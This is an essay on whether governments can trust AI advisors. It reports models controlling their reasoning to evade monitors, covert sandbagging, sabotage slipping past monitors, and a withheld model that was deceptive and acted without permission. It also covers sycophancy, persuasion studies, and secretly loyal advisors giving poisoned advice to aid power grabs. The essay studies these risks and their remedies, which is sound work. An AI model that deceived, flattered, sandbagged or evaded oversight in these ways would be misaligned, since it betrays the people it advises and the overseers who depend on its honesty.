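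Earlier in 2026, OpenAI found that reasoning models struggled to control their chains of thought. That was reassuring, because a model that can't control its reasoning will have difficulty hiding a plan. But when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, its *Safety overview* (2026) said the new model was better at controlling its reasoning than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and less likely to write down anything incriminating. Forkast reports that scores on one measure of control rose from 16.1 per cent for Sol to 60.9 per cent for Astra.

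When OpenAI's testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without being detected and sometimes get sabotage past the company's internal monitors. The testers found no sign that it hid coded messages in ordinary text, which suggests it can evade monitors mainly on tasks that need little reasoning. Planning a long deception of a government would probably take a lot of reasoning.

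OpenAI also reports that Astra is better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. This may well be a real improvement, but the number of flags would also halve if Astra misbehaved as often as Sol and the monitors caught only half as much of it. OpenAI's evidence of evasion comes mostly from tests in which the company told the model to hide, so it doesn't show that Astra hides things on its own initiative. But it does make a drop in flags weaker evidence of good behaviour than it was a year earlier.

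If Astra tried to sandbag covertly, OpenAI "would likely be unable to catch it," according to the company's fuller safety report, as quoted in the AI newsletter Transformer. Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, said he was very worried that Astra was already doing poor work on safety tasks it disliked. This is one employee's suspicion, but if he is right, scheming could be mistaken for honest error. A government that asked such a model how to regulate AI might get a deliberately weak answer and conclude that the subject was difficult.

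OpenAI's Astra model uses a "looped" design, which runs the same parts of the network several times before it writes anything, so more of its work takes place in numbers that people can't read. Experts told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI's example could lead competitors to go further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo urged OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry standard for keeping models' reasoning open to monitoring.

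OpenAI then decided not to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due in October. According to Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, the model showed more deception than its predecessor and was not always honest about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe.

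The decision shows that testing can find dishonesty and that a company will sometimes cancel a release over it. But the model had failed to hide the dishonesty that the tests found. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* says the company will look for the root cause, keep the same base model for later versions, and use training that rewards correct behaviour. If a later version passes the tests, OpenAI will face the question it raised in 2025 of whether the training removed the deception or taught the model to conceal it.

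### Flattery

An AI advisor can be sycophantic without any hidden plan, because developers train models partly on what people like, and people often like agreement. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model flattered users so much, and explained that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback. Later that year, Myra Cheng and colleagues reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did. Participants in their experiments rated flattering answers as better and put more trust in the models that gave them. The questions were about personal conduct rather than policy, but a president's satisfaction with his advisor would be a poor sign of its honesty for the same reason.

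The problem may be getting worse as companies train models harder. In July 2026, Apollo Research reported that the reinforcement learning companies use on their products, which rewards a model for good results, makes the model more inclined to do whatever it thinks its grader rewards. If the grader is a minister, such a model will try to please him. It may give frank advice if he clearly values frankness, but still mislead him on subjects where he can't tell frankness from flattery.

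Checking is hardest on broad strategic questions, because developers have only human opinion to grade the answers against. Greenblatt warns that a model trained this way may learn to imitate human judgement, including its errors. He suggests measuring the effect by deliberately using worse graders. A developer could train one version of an advisor with graders who had an hour to judge each policy paper, then ask experts to judge that version's papers over several weeks. If the experts found that it had learned to impress hurried graders, the developer would have reason to fear that the real advisor had learned to impress the experts. If the quality hardly changed with the worse graders, that would be some evidence that the advisor was trying to get the answer right.

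### Winning the argument without better evidence

Two large studies by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and several universities measured how much AI can change people's political opinions. In one, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults rated their agreement with a statement on a political issue before and after discussing the issue with one of 19 models. The researchers then checked 466,769 of the models' factual claims.

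Models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims. Telling a model to concentrate on information made it 27 per cent more persuasive than just telling it to persuade. But the most persuasive methods also tended to make models less accurate. When the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on information, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. They estimated that an AI designed for maximum persuasion would make about 22 factual claims in a conversation, of which nearly 30 per cent would be inaccurate. If an official needed ten minutes to check each claim, checking them all would take almost four hours, for a conversation that might have lasted ten minutes.

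The models' persuasiveness did not seem to depend on false claims. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but did not become significantly more persuasive. Another training method made models more accurate without making them less persuasive. The inaccuracy therefore looks like a by-product of making so many claims, and developers could probably reduce it. Even then, an advisor could still sway the President with a one-sided selection of true facts.

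Training and instructions affected a model's persuasiveness more than its size did. The researchers had one small model choose, from at least 12 possible replies, the one a second model predicted would be most persuasive. The small model was then at least as persuasive as a much larger commercial model. So a lobbying group would not need one of the largest systems to produce a very persuasive advisor.

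*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled people in 18,978 conversations. The people included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had paid time to prepare and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. AI moved opinions by about 13 points on a 100-point scale and the debaters by about 8. When 43 of the debaters came back after eight hours of practice with a coaching tool built around the AI, they had improved only slightly and were still less persuasive than the AI. In a test with real donations, AI also raised more than three times as much as professional fundraisers.

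Listeners could hardly tell when they were hearing false claims. The share of a speaker's claims that were inaccurate had a correlation of only 0.05 with the listener's sense that the speaker had lied. Inaccurate claims were also as strongly associated with a feeling of having learned a lot as accurate ones were. A president's feeling of being well informed after a briefing is therefore weak evidence that the briefing was accurate.

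These were online conversations between strangers, and a president has staff to challenge what he hears. But AI's advantage over human persuaders was only slightly smaller among people who already knew more about the issue. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on a voter might therefore fade long before an election, but a president who had to answer an ultimatum the same afternoon would decide while it was close to its strongest.

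The AI was no longer more persuasive than the coached debaters when the researchers limited it to messages of about 50 words and made it take about a minute and a half to reply, as the debaters did. Under these limits, it made about 12 factual claims in a conversation instead of 37. Leaders could do something similar without any technical knowledge, by insisting on short written advice and leaving time for staff to check each claim. They would lose some useful information, and the rule would be hard to keep in crises, when people most want fast advice.

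### What each remedy could show a president

An advisor's readable reasoning is the easiest evidence for a president to understand, since he or an official he trusts can read it. If it contains a plan to deceive him, he can recognize that without an expert's help. Finding no such plan is much weaker evidence of honesty, because a model that can control what it writes may have left the plan out. The reasoning may also be hard to follow. Apollo Research found that models' reasoning could run to many pages without a clear conclusion, and that models sometimes used words in odd ways of their own. The president would probably rely on another AI to read the reasoning, and would then have to decide whether to trust that AI.

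Interpretability researchers could provide evidence that doesn't depend on what the advisor chooses to write. Suppose they have a lie detector that passes 90 per cent of aligned models and catches 90 per cent of schemers. If the advisor passes, the chance that it is aligned rises from 80 to about 97 per cent. Asking it 200 ordinary questions could never achieve that. But the President can't judge whether the detector works. Greenblatt notes that researchers would first have to test such a method on other cases, and then have some reason to think the results carried over. They could test it on models they had given a hidden goal, such as the version of o4-mini whose goal was to sabotage its successor. But a model that had developed its own goals might hide them differently. If the detector caught only half of such schemers, a pass would raise the chance that the advisor is aligned only to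 88 per cent.

Rival advisors could criticise each other's advice while the President listened. This works well when a criticism leads to something he can check. If the second advisor points out that a satellite photograph was taken before the agreement began, an official can look at the date. It works badly when the advisors disagree about how China's leaders think or how a new kind of AI will behave, because the President then has to judge which argument is better. The persuasion studies suggest that he might choose whichever advisor made more claims. Giving both advisors the same strict word limit would help. They would also need different origins, for the reasons in the earlier calculation.

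An outside auditor could examine things that a president would never see, such as an advisor's training data and its developer's unpublished test results. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Shelves New Model Due to Safety Worries* (2026) reports that 22 scientists and other experts, including Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, have asked policymakers to place auditors inside the leading AI companies. Apollo Research argues that outsiders should also evaluate models during training. OpenAI has already allowed something similar on a small scale by giving Apollo limited access to the hidden reasoning of o3 and o4-mini for their joint study.

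Auditors could make the other remedies more useful. They could find out whether a company had rewarded its model for reasoning that looked good, whether a developer had trained an advisor to persuade, or whether two supposedly independent advisors had learned from the same data. They might have more trouble finding an advisor's secret loyalty to one person or faction, and the President could be no more certain than the auditors' methods allowed. He would still be trusting people instead of judging the evidence himself. But governments already know something about choosing auditors. For example, they can pay them independently and include people from opposing parties. The auditors would also need protection from persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues mention the danger that a misaligned AI could influence its auditors.

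### What the optimists answer

Carl Shulman's answer to most of these problems is to check whether systems built by rivals agree. If models from the American left, the American right and China all reported that China was cheating, a shared political bias would be a very unlikely explanation. The calculation for two advisors supports him if the systems have separate origins, but less so if they all learned from much the same text by much the same methods, because rival builders could then build in the same fault without intending to.

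According to Transformer, OpenAI relies mainly on making models better aligned and treats monitoring their reasoning as an additional layer of protection. That order is sensible, since an aligned model would not do the things a monitor is meant to catch. But a president has to know whether the alignment worked. OpenAI says Astra's results show the importance of ways to audit alignment beyond reading a model's reasoning. In a passage that Engadget quotes, the company also says the industry has not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep advancing at full speed "for much longer."

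There may still be time to improve the methods. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told Wiblin that models are now capable enough for researchers to study scheming but can't yet hide it completely. He also thinks this period is ending, which is a reason to do the research quickly or to slow the development of models.

Greenblatt expects companies to solve a large part of the problem for commercial reasons. Customers want AI that follows instructions and reports its work truthfully, and they soon notice when it fails at a short task. He also thinks AI could eventually reason more honestly than people do. Developers can train it to give evidence the right weight across thousands of subjects, and can run experiments on its reasoning that nobody could run on a human advisor. He doesn't think disagreement among human experts makes AI advice hopeless, since a president who relied on those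 experts would face it too. In all of this he assumes, as he does in most of his essay, that the AI is not scheming.

A president can also ask for advice that requires less trust. In the example, instead of asking whether China is cheating, he could ask the advisor to name a building, a week and the records that would prove a violation. Inspectors could then check the site, and the advisor's reasons for suggesting it would hardly matter. This would work for many questions about treaties, but not for the question of whether to let the advisor design its own successor. Greenblatt thinks people could need many months or even years to check several years' worth of AI work on messy questions like that one.

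## Whether leaders would ask for the advice and follow it

A government could have an accurate, honest AI advisor and still make the same decisions it would have made without one. Suppose the advisor correctly concludes that a rival will finish a dangerous AI system within a year, and that the rival would probably accept an offer of talks now. That advice could fail to matter at any of four steps:

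1. Nobody in the government asks for it.
2. Somebody asks, but the answer reaches the leader after the decision.
3. The leader hears it in time and doesn't believe it.
4. The leader believes it and overrides it, because he wants something else more.

Losses at each step multiply. For example, a government might consult its advisor on three in ten of the decisions where advice could help, and get six in ten of the answers in time. If the leader believes seven in ten of those and acts on six in ten of the ones he believes, the advice affects fewer than 8 per cent of the decisions. A more convincing advisor, whose every answer the leader believed, would raise the figure only to about 11 per cent. If officials instead asked twice as often, it would rise to about 15 per cent.

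### Accurate forecasts that few officials used

In 2010, American intelligence agencies opened a prediction market on their classified network. Analysts used points instead of money to trade contracts on future events, and the price of a contract showed how likely the traders thought the event was. Some 4,300 people made about 190,000 forecasts, which were more accurate than the predictions in traditional intelligence reports. The market closed after its funding ran out in 2020.

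Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022), in *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*, interviewed 25 national security professionals to find out why the US intelligence agencies' prediction market had so little effect. One interviewee estimated that analysts had cited the market in only 10 to 20 finished reports over its lifetime, or once for every 9,500 to 19,000 forecasts. The agencies had also paid for the tournament that Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers won with their superforecasters. The tournament's forecasts were even more accurate than the market's, but no interviewee knew of any attempt to use them in a finished report.

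The researchers asked how such projects could become permanent, and sorted the answers by the obstacle they implied. Fifteen of the 25 people described bureaucratic politics. No office was responsible for putting the forecasts to use. The National Intelligence Council took on the market for a while, then returned it to the research agency that had built it, but that agency decided running a finished system was not its job. Analysts also had little to gain from the forecasts, because a market gives a junior analyst's view the same weight as a senior one's and records who was wrong.

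Fourteen people said that decision-makers weren't interested. One argued that most important choices in foreign policy don't depend on whether the chance of something is 20 or 40 per cent. Twelve said that officials didn't know how accurate the forecasts were. One analyst had assumed the forecasts came from bored colleagues without a real job. Only two people mentioned difficulty using the tools, and two mentioned distrust of methods they couldn't follow.

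That last result is surprising, given how hard it is to check an AI advisor's honesty. It may mean only that most officials never got far enough to worry about the method. When the researchers asked what should accompany a forecast in a report, most people wanted an explanation of how it was made. Samotin and colleagues also found their interviewees largely through earlier forecasting projects, so the interviewees already knew the tools. Nobody had tested their opinions about causes.

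Britain's experience seems to have been similar. In February 2023, INFER (2023), an American forecasting programme, reported that the British government's platform, Cosmic Bazaar, had 2,000 forecasters from 41 departments and several allied countries. *Why Forecasting Fails Decision Makers*, an essay by a former Treasury adviser who now runs a forecasting organisation, says Britain has since closed its internal forecasting market, probably meaning Cosmic Bazaar. INFER became the RAND Forecasting Initiative, which the Federation of American Scientists' *Collaborative Intelligence* suggested as a possible home for a new government programme. RAND has since shut it down, after 3,433 people had made about 200,000 forecasts. *Why I generally don't recommend internal prediction markets or forecasting tournaments*, by a veteran of Tetlock's project, says the few private organisations that tried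 these methods have mostly given them up.

An AI advisor would remove some of these obstacles. The prediction market produced a number without a reason, while a language model can explain its forecast, answer questions about it and identify which choice it affects. The former Treasury adviser says that senior officials often don't know which risks to look at. People who build AI forecasting tools told him that their users wanted help finding the right questions more than probabilities. An AI advisor could help officials find those questions through conversation.

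But a more capable advisor might make the bureaucratic problem worse. Lawfare attributes part of the earlier failure to officials who feared that forecasting would upend their careers or the standing of subject experts. A system that could do most of an analyst's work would give them much more to fear. In *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft*, Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro (2026) try to lower this resistance by presenting forecasting as an addition to methods analysts already use, such as scenario planning.

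Most of the people who complained about a lack of interest thought one powerful supporter could overcome it. If a senior official regularly asked to see the forecasts, analysts would have a reason to supply them. Fifteen of the 25 also wanted to require analysts to mention the forecasts and explain any disagreement with them. Opponents thought analysts would follow such a rule only as a formality. A senior supporter is quicker to arrange than a new rule, but a programme that depends on one person may end when that person leaves.

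### Who already asks

In *The AI Adoption Gap*, Vaintrob (2025) warned that the US federal government was falling behind the private sector in using AI. She argued that if the gap kept growing, the government would be unable to respond to threats to human survival from AI, and its democratic institutions would lose legitimacy. A critic replied on the Effective Altruism Forum that the dangers of increasing the government's use of AI needed more attention, beginning with its growing dependence on AI systems.

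The gap between government and private-sector use of AI may be smaller than it looks. According to Gallup, fewer than 0.3 per cent of public-sector job advertisements relate to AI, compared with almost 2 per cent across the economy, yet public employees' use of AI at work has stayed fairly close to that of private employees, especially in 2025. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* notes that three administrations in a row have made adoption a priority. But Brookings' *How DOGE's modernization mission may have inadvertently undermined federal AI adoption* argues that Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency made adoption harder by presenting AI as a way to cut staff.

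These figures are weak evidence of what leaders do, because an official who uses a chatbot to summarise a document isn't getting advice about a treaty. The armed forces have gone further. In the war against Iran, American commanders reportedly used an AI system called Maven to get information about possible targets in minutes instead of hours or days (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin 2026, *What is Human in Judgment?*). Earlier, 20 people in an Army corps had used Maven to match the work of a targeting staff of more than 2,000 in the Iraq war. Maven spread quickly because it sped up a job that commanders had already decided to do, and fewer people would be eager to use a system that raised doubts about whether to fight the war.

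The United Arab Emirates has gone furthest in giving AI a formal place among its leaders. In June 2025 its prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, announced that a "National Artificial Intelligence System" would join the cabinet as an advisory member in January 2026 (The National, *Sheikh Mohammed announces AI system to become advisory UAE Cabinet member*, 2025). The Abu Dhabi Media Office's *National Artificial Intelligence System* describes it as an advisory member of all federal, ministerial and government company boards. In January 2026 the cabinet's secretary-general said that AI could inform decisions but that "responsibility and authority must always remain firmly human" (UAE Cabinet, *Maryam Al Hammadi*, 2026).

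A seat in the cabinet means somebody will ask the system for advice, probably early enough to use it, but it is much less clear whether ministers will follow that advice. Middle East AI News' *AI advisors for all UAE government* says the announcement followed successful trials with the cabinet, but a trial could succeed because ministers found the system convenient. To know whether it improved their decisions, an outsider would need a dated record of what the system recommended, what ministers had intended before they heard the recommendation, and what they then did. Without such a record, the outsider could not easily tell a cabinet that always follows good advice from one that asks the system to justify what it has already decided.

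Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, has used AI less formally. In August 2025 he told a business newspaper that he often asked chatbots for a second opinion. *AI in government?* (Danh 2025) quotes two of his questions: "What have others done? And should we think the complete opposite?" The second question is sensible because chatbots tend to agree with their users. According to Slashdot's *Swedish PM Under Fire For Using AI In Role*, his spokesman said that he did not give the chatbots sensitive information and used their answers only as a rough guide. Withholding sensitive information from a commercial service is prudent, but it also prevents the chatbots from advising on decisions that depend on secrets, including most of the decisions in the hopeful scenarios.

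Technology experts criticized Swedish prime minister Ulf Kristersson in 2025 for his remarks about consulting AI. Carl Shulman expects that leaders will one day look bad for ignoring AI advice, but as long as asking for it draws criticism, they have a reason to consult AI in private, where voters can't find out what it told them.

### Getting through the office in time

Even when officials ask, several people may handle the answer before a minister sees it. The former Treasury adviser writes in *Why Forecasting Fails Decision Makers* that a minister's private office or a senior official would probably send a paper back as too technical if it contained a raw percentage. Some ministers he worked with couldn't read a graph properly. He thinks forecasts are most useful earlier in the process, when two people in a meeting discover their estimates are 40 percentage points apart and have to explain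 why. On his account, an AI advisor could improve a decision without the minister knowing anyone had consulted it.

Even when an advisor's warnings are public, a leader may read only his staff's version of them. A minister can be blamed for ignoring a published warning of a 40 per cent risk, but his staff may have changed it to "some risk" before he read it. A leader who talked to the advisor directly would avoid that problem, but his officials would have less chance to catch a mistake.

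A government that waited for a crisis before adopting an advisor would face longer delays. It would have to approve the system, buy it, connect it to secret files and train people to use it, which might take as long as building its own tool. A company that kept a suitable advisor ready for emergencies could shorten the work, but it couldn't do the government's part in advance without the government's help.

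Exercises suggest that governments might move slowly. *Intelligence Rising* is a strategy game in which players act as governments and technology companies racing to build advanced AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, totaling almost 200 hours. An independent interviewer asked the three people who had led the games what kept happening in them.

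In the games, the players' governments usually made policy slowly and in reaction to events, and the delay could make the situation less stable. The three leaders concluded that states would always be dealing with the effects of the last generation of AI unless they controlled the pace of progress or invested in anticipating what came next. A forecasting advisor would be one such investment. Players who sought cooperation usually achieved it only when governments imposed it, and deception was common even after they had agreed to slow down. Companies often stressed safety to governments while giving it less priority internally.

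The people who ran the game also concluded that changing how powerful actors develop AI takes more than giving them information. Someone has to find out what influences those actors and use it. This challenges any account in which better advice is enough, but the evidence is weak. They were reporting their own impressions of games they ran partly to raise awareness of catastrophic risks, and the players were not real heads of government. Even American players found it hard to switch from playing a president of one party to playing one of the other. Still, governments in Kokotajlo's war games were slow to react too.

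### When people trust a machine too much or too little

Leaders could rely on an AI advisor more than its accuracy justifies, which psychologists call automation bias. They could also reject its advice despite good evidence that it is better than their own judgement, which is known as algorithm aversion.

American forces have made the mistakes of rejecting correct information from an automated system and of relying too much on automation. In 1988 the warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification. In 2003, errors in the automated tracking and identification systems of Patriot missile batteries contributed to two accidents that killed three people. The crews normally left the system on its automatic settings.

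*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested what makes each mistake more likely. In 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, the researchers surveyed 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile by comparing its wings and tail with a guide. They then saw a recommendation, supposedly from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers varied whether the recommendation was right and whether its source had been extensively tested.

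In Horowitz and Kahn's study of 9,000 people, those who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this with the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate how well they understand a subject. If leaders are similar, a president who has used a chatbot a few times may be more likely to follow bad advice than one who has never tried it. But the study included few experts, since only 25 participants answered its questions about AI correctly.

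In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, and compared them with 702 members of the earlier sample who were of similar age and had attended university. They looked at the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer themselves, and at cases where the AI contradicted a participant's first answer.

| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
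| Followed wrong AI advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Rejected correct AI advice | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The cadets were less than half as likely as the public to follow the AI's bad advice, but they rejected its good advice about as often. The percentages are shares of all the cases in which the AI disagreed, including those in which it was wrong, so both groups rejected more than 45 per cent of the correct advice they received.

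The cadets did pay attention to testing, changing their answers in 8.5 per cent of cases when the source had been tested extensively and in 4.6 per cent when its testing was incomplete. For the public the figures were almost identical, at 11.7 and 11.4 per cent. The cadets' response suggests that some people respond to evidence of reliability, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes that leaders will rely on advisors with good records.

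Training may not be the reason. The cadets volunteered, took the survey three years later than the public, and had identified 77 per cent of the practice aircraft correctly, compared with the public's 52 per cent. The better someone is at a task, the more sense it makes to keep their first answer. The cadets' lower rate of automation bias remained after a statistical adjustment for practice scores and knowledge of AI. But participants who rejected correct advice may have trusted their own judgment without particularly distrusting AI.

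A president deciding whether China is cheating has no picture to check. He may be less confident in his own view than someone looking at a picture of a wing, and people with little confidence in themselves tend to rely more on a machine. He also has far more to lose. The experiments can't show which of these differences would matter more, or whether a cabinet debating the question would behave like one person at a screen.

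An advisor's accuracy could also make leaders careless. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more errors of automation bias with a machine that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. The long records of accuracy that Shulman and Goldhaber hope for would therefore give leaders less reason to keep checking, and they may miss what the advisor leaves out. A president who has learned to expect a warning before every crisis could take silence to mean that nothing is wrong. The experiment with cadets did not test this kind of error.

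### Leaders who believe the advice and want something else

Correct advice, even perfectly explained, does not change what a leader gains or loses by following it. Governments have had detailed public reports on the dangers of climate change for decades, and most accept the science, but they have done less than the reports say is necessary. The costs of cutting emissions fall on today's voters, while many of the benefits go to other countries or to people who can't yet vote. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the President still chooses to race after a superhuman advisor explains the dangers.

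The usual reply is that public advice alters a leader's incentives by changing what other people know. Suppose a president cares only about his own support and would lose 10 points of it by slowing AI development. If he doesn't slow it, there is a 25 per cent chance of a serious accident before the next election. He would lose 20 points after an accident that nobody had predicted, so his expected loss from refusing to slow down is 5 points, and he refuses. If a widely trusted advisor had publicly warned of the accident, voters would blame the president more and he would lose 60 points. His expected loss from refusing is then 15 points, so he slows down.

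This works only if voters can punish him in time. If four-fifths of the danger falls after the election, he loses an expected 3 points by refusing, and he goes back to racing. Such delays may be one reason public reports on climate change have achieved so little. The consequences of a fast-moving AI race would come sooner, so public advice could have more effect on it than on the climate. But voters couldn't punish him after a catastrophe that killed them or ended elections.

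Public advice also changes what rivals know. If people in both Washington and Beijing hear the same trusted warning, each government has more reason to think that the other wants a deal. But each may also learn that the other is under pressure at home to sign one, and so hold out for better terms. A leader who expected this, or who feared that the advice might embarrass him, would prefer to hear it privately. Someone other than the leader would therefore have to decide to make the advice public.

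### What happened in September 2026

In September 2026, some of the people who know most about AI publicly advised governments to slow it down. On 12 September, Dario Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that called for external evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", according to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development* (2026). The President received this advice from people who obviously stood to profit from building AI quickly, which might have made it more credible.

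President Trump rejected the central request. Axios reported that by 14 September he had said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. On 26 September he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military and trade talks continue*, 2026).

Trump did accept some related measures. After his summit with Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for discussing AI incidents and a continuing dialogue with China on superintelligence. On 29 September he and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board committees. The Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), described the accord as voluntary.

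The accord resembles Amodei's request for outside evaluators, and the dialogue resembles his request for global cooperation, but neither limits how fast companies can develop AI. The President adopted the measures that would slow the United States only a little and rejected the one that would have slowed it a lot, as the incentive objection would predict. But the dialogue might have come out of the summit even if Amodei had written nothing, since summits between presidents have many purposes. It is also hard to tell from outside whether Trump disbelieved the warning or believed it and cared more about staying ahead of China.

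The episode is a limited test of AI advisors because humans gave the advice. They had no scored record of forecasts that voters could look up, and they did not all agree. Mark Zuckerberg implied that the whole industry did not need to slow down, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). A president who wanted to keep going could point to an expert who agreed with him. An AI advisor with a long public record would have been harder to dismiss. But if Amodei's or Altman's company had built it, a president who suspected them of wanting rules to hold back competitors would have had the same reason to distrust it.

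## Who controls the advisor and who else has one

An accurate, honest AI advisor makes a leader better at getting what he wants if he follows its advice. That is good for almost everyone if he wants to end an epidemic, but if he wants to stay in office after his term ends, the same advisor could truthfully tell him which judges would give way and which generals to retire first.

Developers can train an advisor to refuse such requests. The philosopher Will MacAskill, a senior research fellow at Forethought, described the range of possibilities to Wiblin in an interview recorded in February 2026. It runs from a wholly obedient AI, which is like a hammer in its owner's hand, to an AI with goals of its own, which helps people only when doing so happens to suit those goals. A wholly obedient advisor would serve an ambitious president as readily as a modest one. A more independent advisor might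 refuse the ambitious president, but whoever decided what it refuses would then have power over the president.

### Turning advice into power

In the past, anyone who wanted to seize a country needed help from soldiers and officials, some of whom might refuse or expose the plot. In a 2025 report for Forethought on AI-enabled coups, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued that AI could do the work of these people. Leaders could replace their staff with AI systems loyal only to them. The head of an AI project could build secret loyalties into its models. A few people could also keep for themselves AI systems with superhuman skills in strategy, persuasion or hacking.

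*AI 2027* explains how someone with exclusive control of a superintelligent advisor could gain power through good advice alone. He could learn which alliances to form and how to run a perfect campaign, while denying competitors the same help. He could also gain a slight edge in every deal. If each deal left his party 2 per cent stronger relative to its rival, it would be about 2.7 times as strong after 50 deals, though no single deal would have looked like a power grab.

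A president could also replace his subordinates with AI. Where the law requires a human, he could appoint the most loyal person he can find and tell them to follow the AI's instructions. The AI would still formally be an advisor, and a human would hold the power to decide.

An AI with a *secret loyalty* serves one person or faction while appearing to serve its official principal. In the scenario, a few executives and security staff could secretly add such a loyalty to the document that sets out the model's goals. A chief executive whose orders the model already follows could also tell it to make the next model loyal to him. Kokotajlo and his co-authors think this would probably be legal, so training the model to obey the law might not prevent it. Each model could then pass the loyalty on to its successor while the public came to trust them.

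A secretly loyal advisor could give *poisoned advice*, which looks helpful but benefits the person the advisor serves. Suppose an opposition leader asks which of two states to campaign in. The advisor puts her chances in the better one at 47 per cent, when its real estimate is 52, so she goes to the other. Scoring the advisor's past forecasts against results would give her little protection, because it would take about 400 forecasts of close contests, all with the same five-point error, to distinguish the error clearly from chance, and she has only one election. She would do better to ask a second advisor, built by a different developer, because that advisor would probably not share the loyalty.

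In November 2027 of the scenario, several people at OpenBrain and in the government are tempted by such plans. Some hold back because they are not ruthless enough. Others fear that their allies will lose their nerve, or that the AIs will betray them. OpenBrain's return to readable reasoning also makes a plot harder to hide, because researchers can spot hidden loyalties in it as well as misaligned thoughts.

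People tempted to take over the world don't admit, even to themselves, that they want to. An executive tells himself that his company has to act first because the President will soon take personal command of the AIs, while the President tells himself that nobody voted for the executive. In Fearon's model of preventive war, a side that expects to be weaker later similarly has a reason to strike now. An honest advisor could give each man more reason to act first by correctly telling him what the other is considering.

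A plotter would also run the risk that a misaligned AI could take the power for itself. A reader commenting on Forethought's report *AI-enabled coups* on the forum LessWrong points out that people who use AI to seize power have to trust it and can't easily use other people to control it. This might deter a careful plotter, but probably not one who had followed the same advisor for years and found it right every time.

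### Three safeguards for strategic advisors

*AI 2027* suggests three ways to use superintelligent political advisors without enabling power grabs:

1. Publish the principles by which the AIs choose what advice to give.
2. Share certain capabilities so widely that no person or faction has much better ones than everyone else.
3. Allow the use of particularly powerful capabilities only while many people, with AIs of their own to help them, are watching.

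Published principles might say that an advisor will help any candidate write a speech but won't help anyone postpone an election. Journalists could ask it to do both and report what happened. Legal requests are harder to write rules for. For example, a president may lawfully appoint judges and ask which candidates are most likely to rule in his favour.

MacAskill would go somewhat further than refusals and give AI broad, uncontroversial "prosocial drives", such as a tendency to mention effects on other people, without having it promote a particular moral view. Wiblin worried that users would find it disturbing if an AI built by people with a different philosophy subtly changed its answers to influence them. Published principles would let users see which way an advisor was meant to lean, but would not show that the model followed them. A secretly loyal advisor could refuse every journalist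 who asked it to help postpone an election and still help the one person it served.

The most direct answer to exclusive access is to share access more widely. The AI Futures Project's 2026 plan would spread power across more companies and countries, according to Axios. MacAskill similarly argues that several democracies should build superintelligence together instead of leaving it to the United States. He thinks any one democracy has a reasonable chance of becoming authoritarian during the transition, but that five are unlikely to all do so.

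If each of the five partner countries had an independent 20 per cent chance of becoming authoritarian, the chance that all of them would is about 1 in 3,000. But the chance that at least one would is about two in three, so the arrangement has to be safe even with an authoritarian member. MacAskill proposes that the partners write the AI's constitution together. Each would want it to forbid the AI from helping anyone overthrow democracy in another partner country, which would make it less likely that any of them became authoritarian. This protection would be weaker if the same crisis pushed several of them towards authoritarian rule at once.

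Some capabilities are too dangerous to share widely. When OpenBrain's testers ask Safer-3 for the most dangerous thing it could do, it offers plans for an artificial organism that would probably destroy the biosphere. For reasons like this, some people who worry about human extinction want very few actors, perhaps only one, to control advanced AI. MacAskill rejects that view, though he doesn't think it is insane. The people who reach absolute power have often been terrible. Nobody around an absolute ruler can push back when he is wrong, and an AI advisor that simply obeyed him wouldn't push back either.

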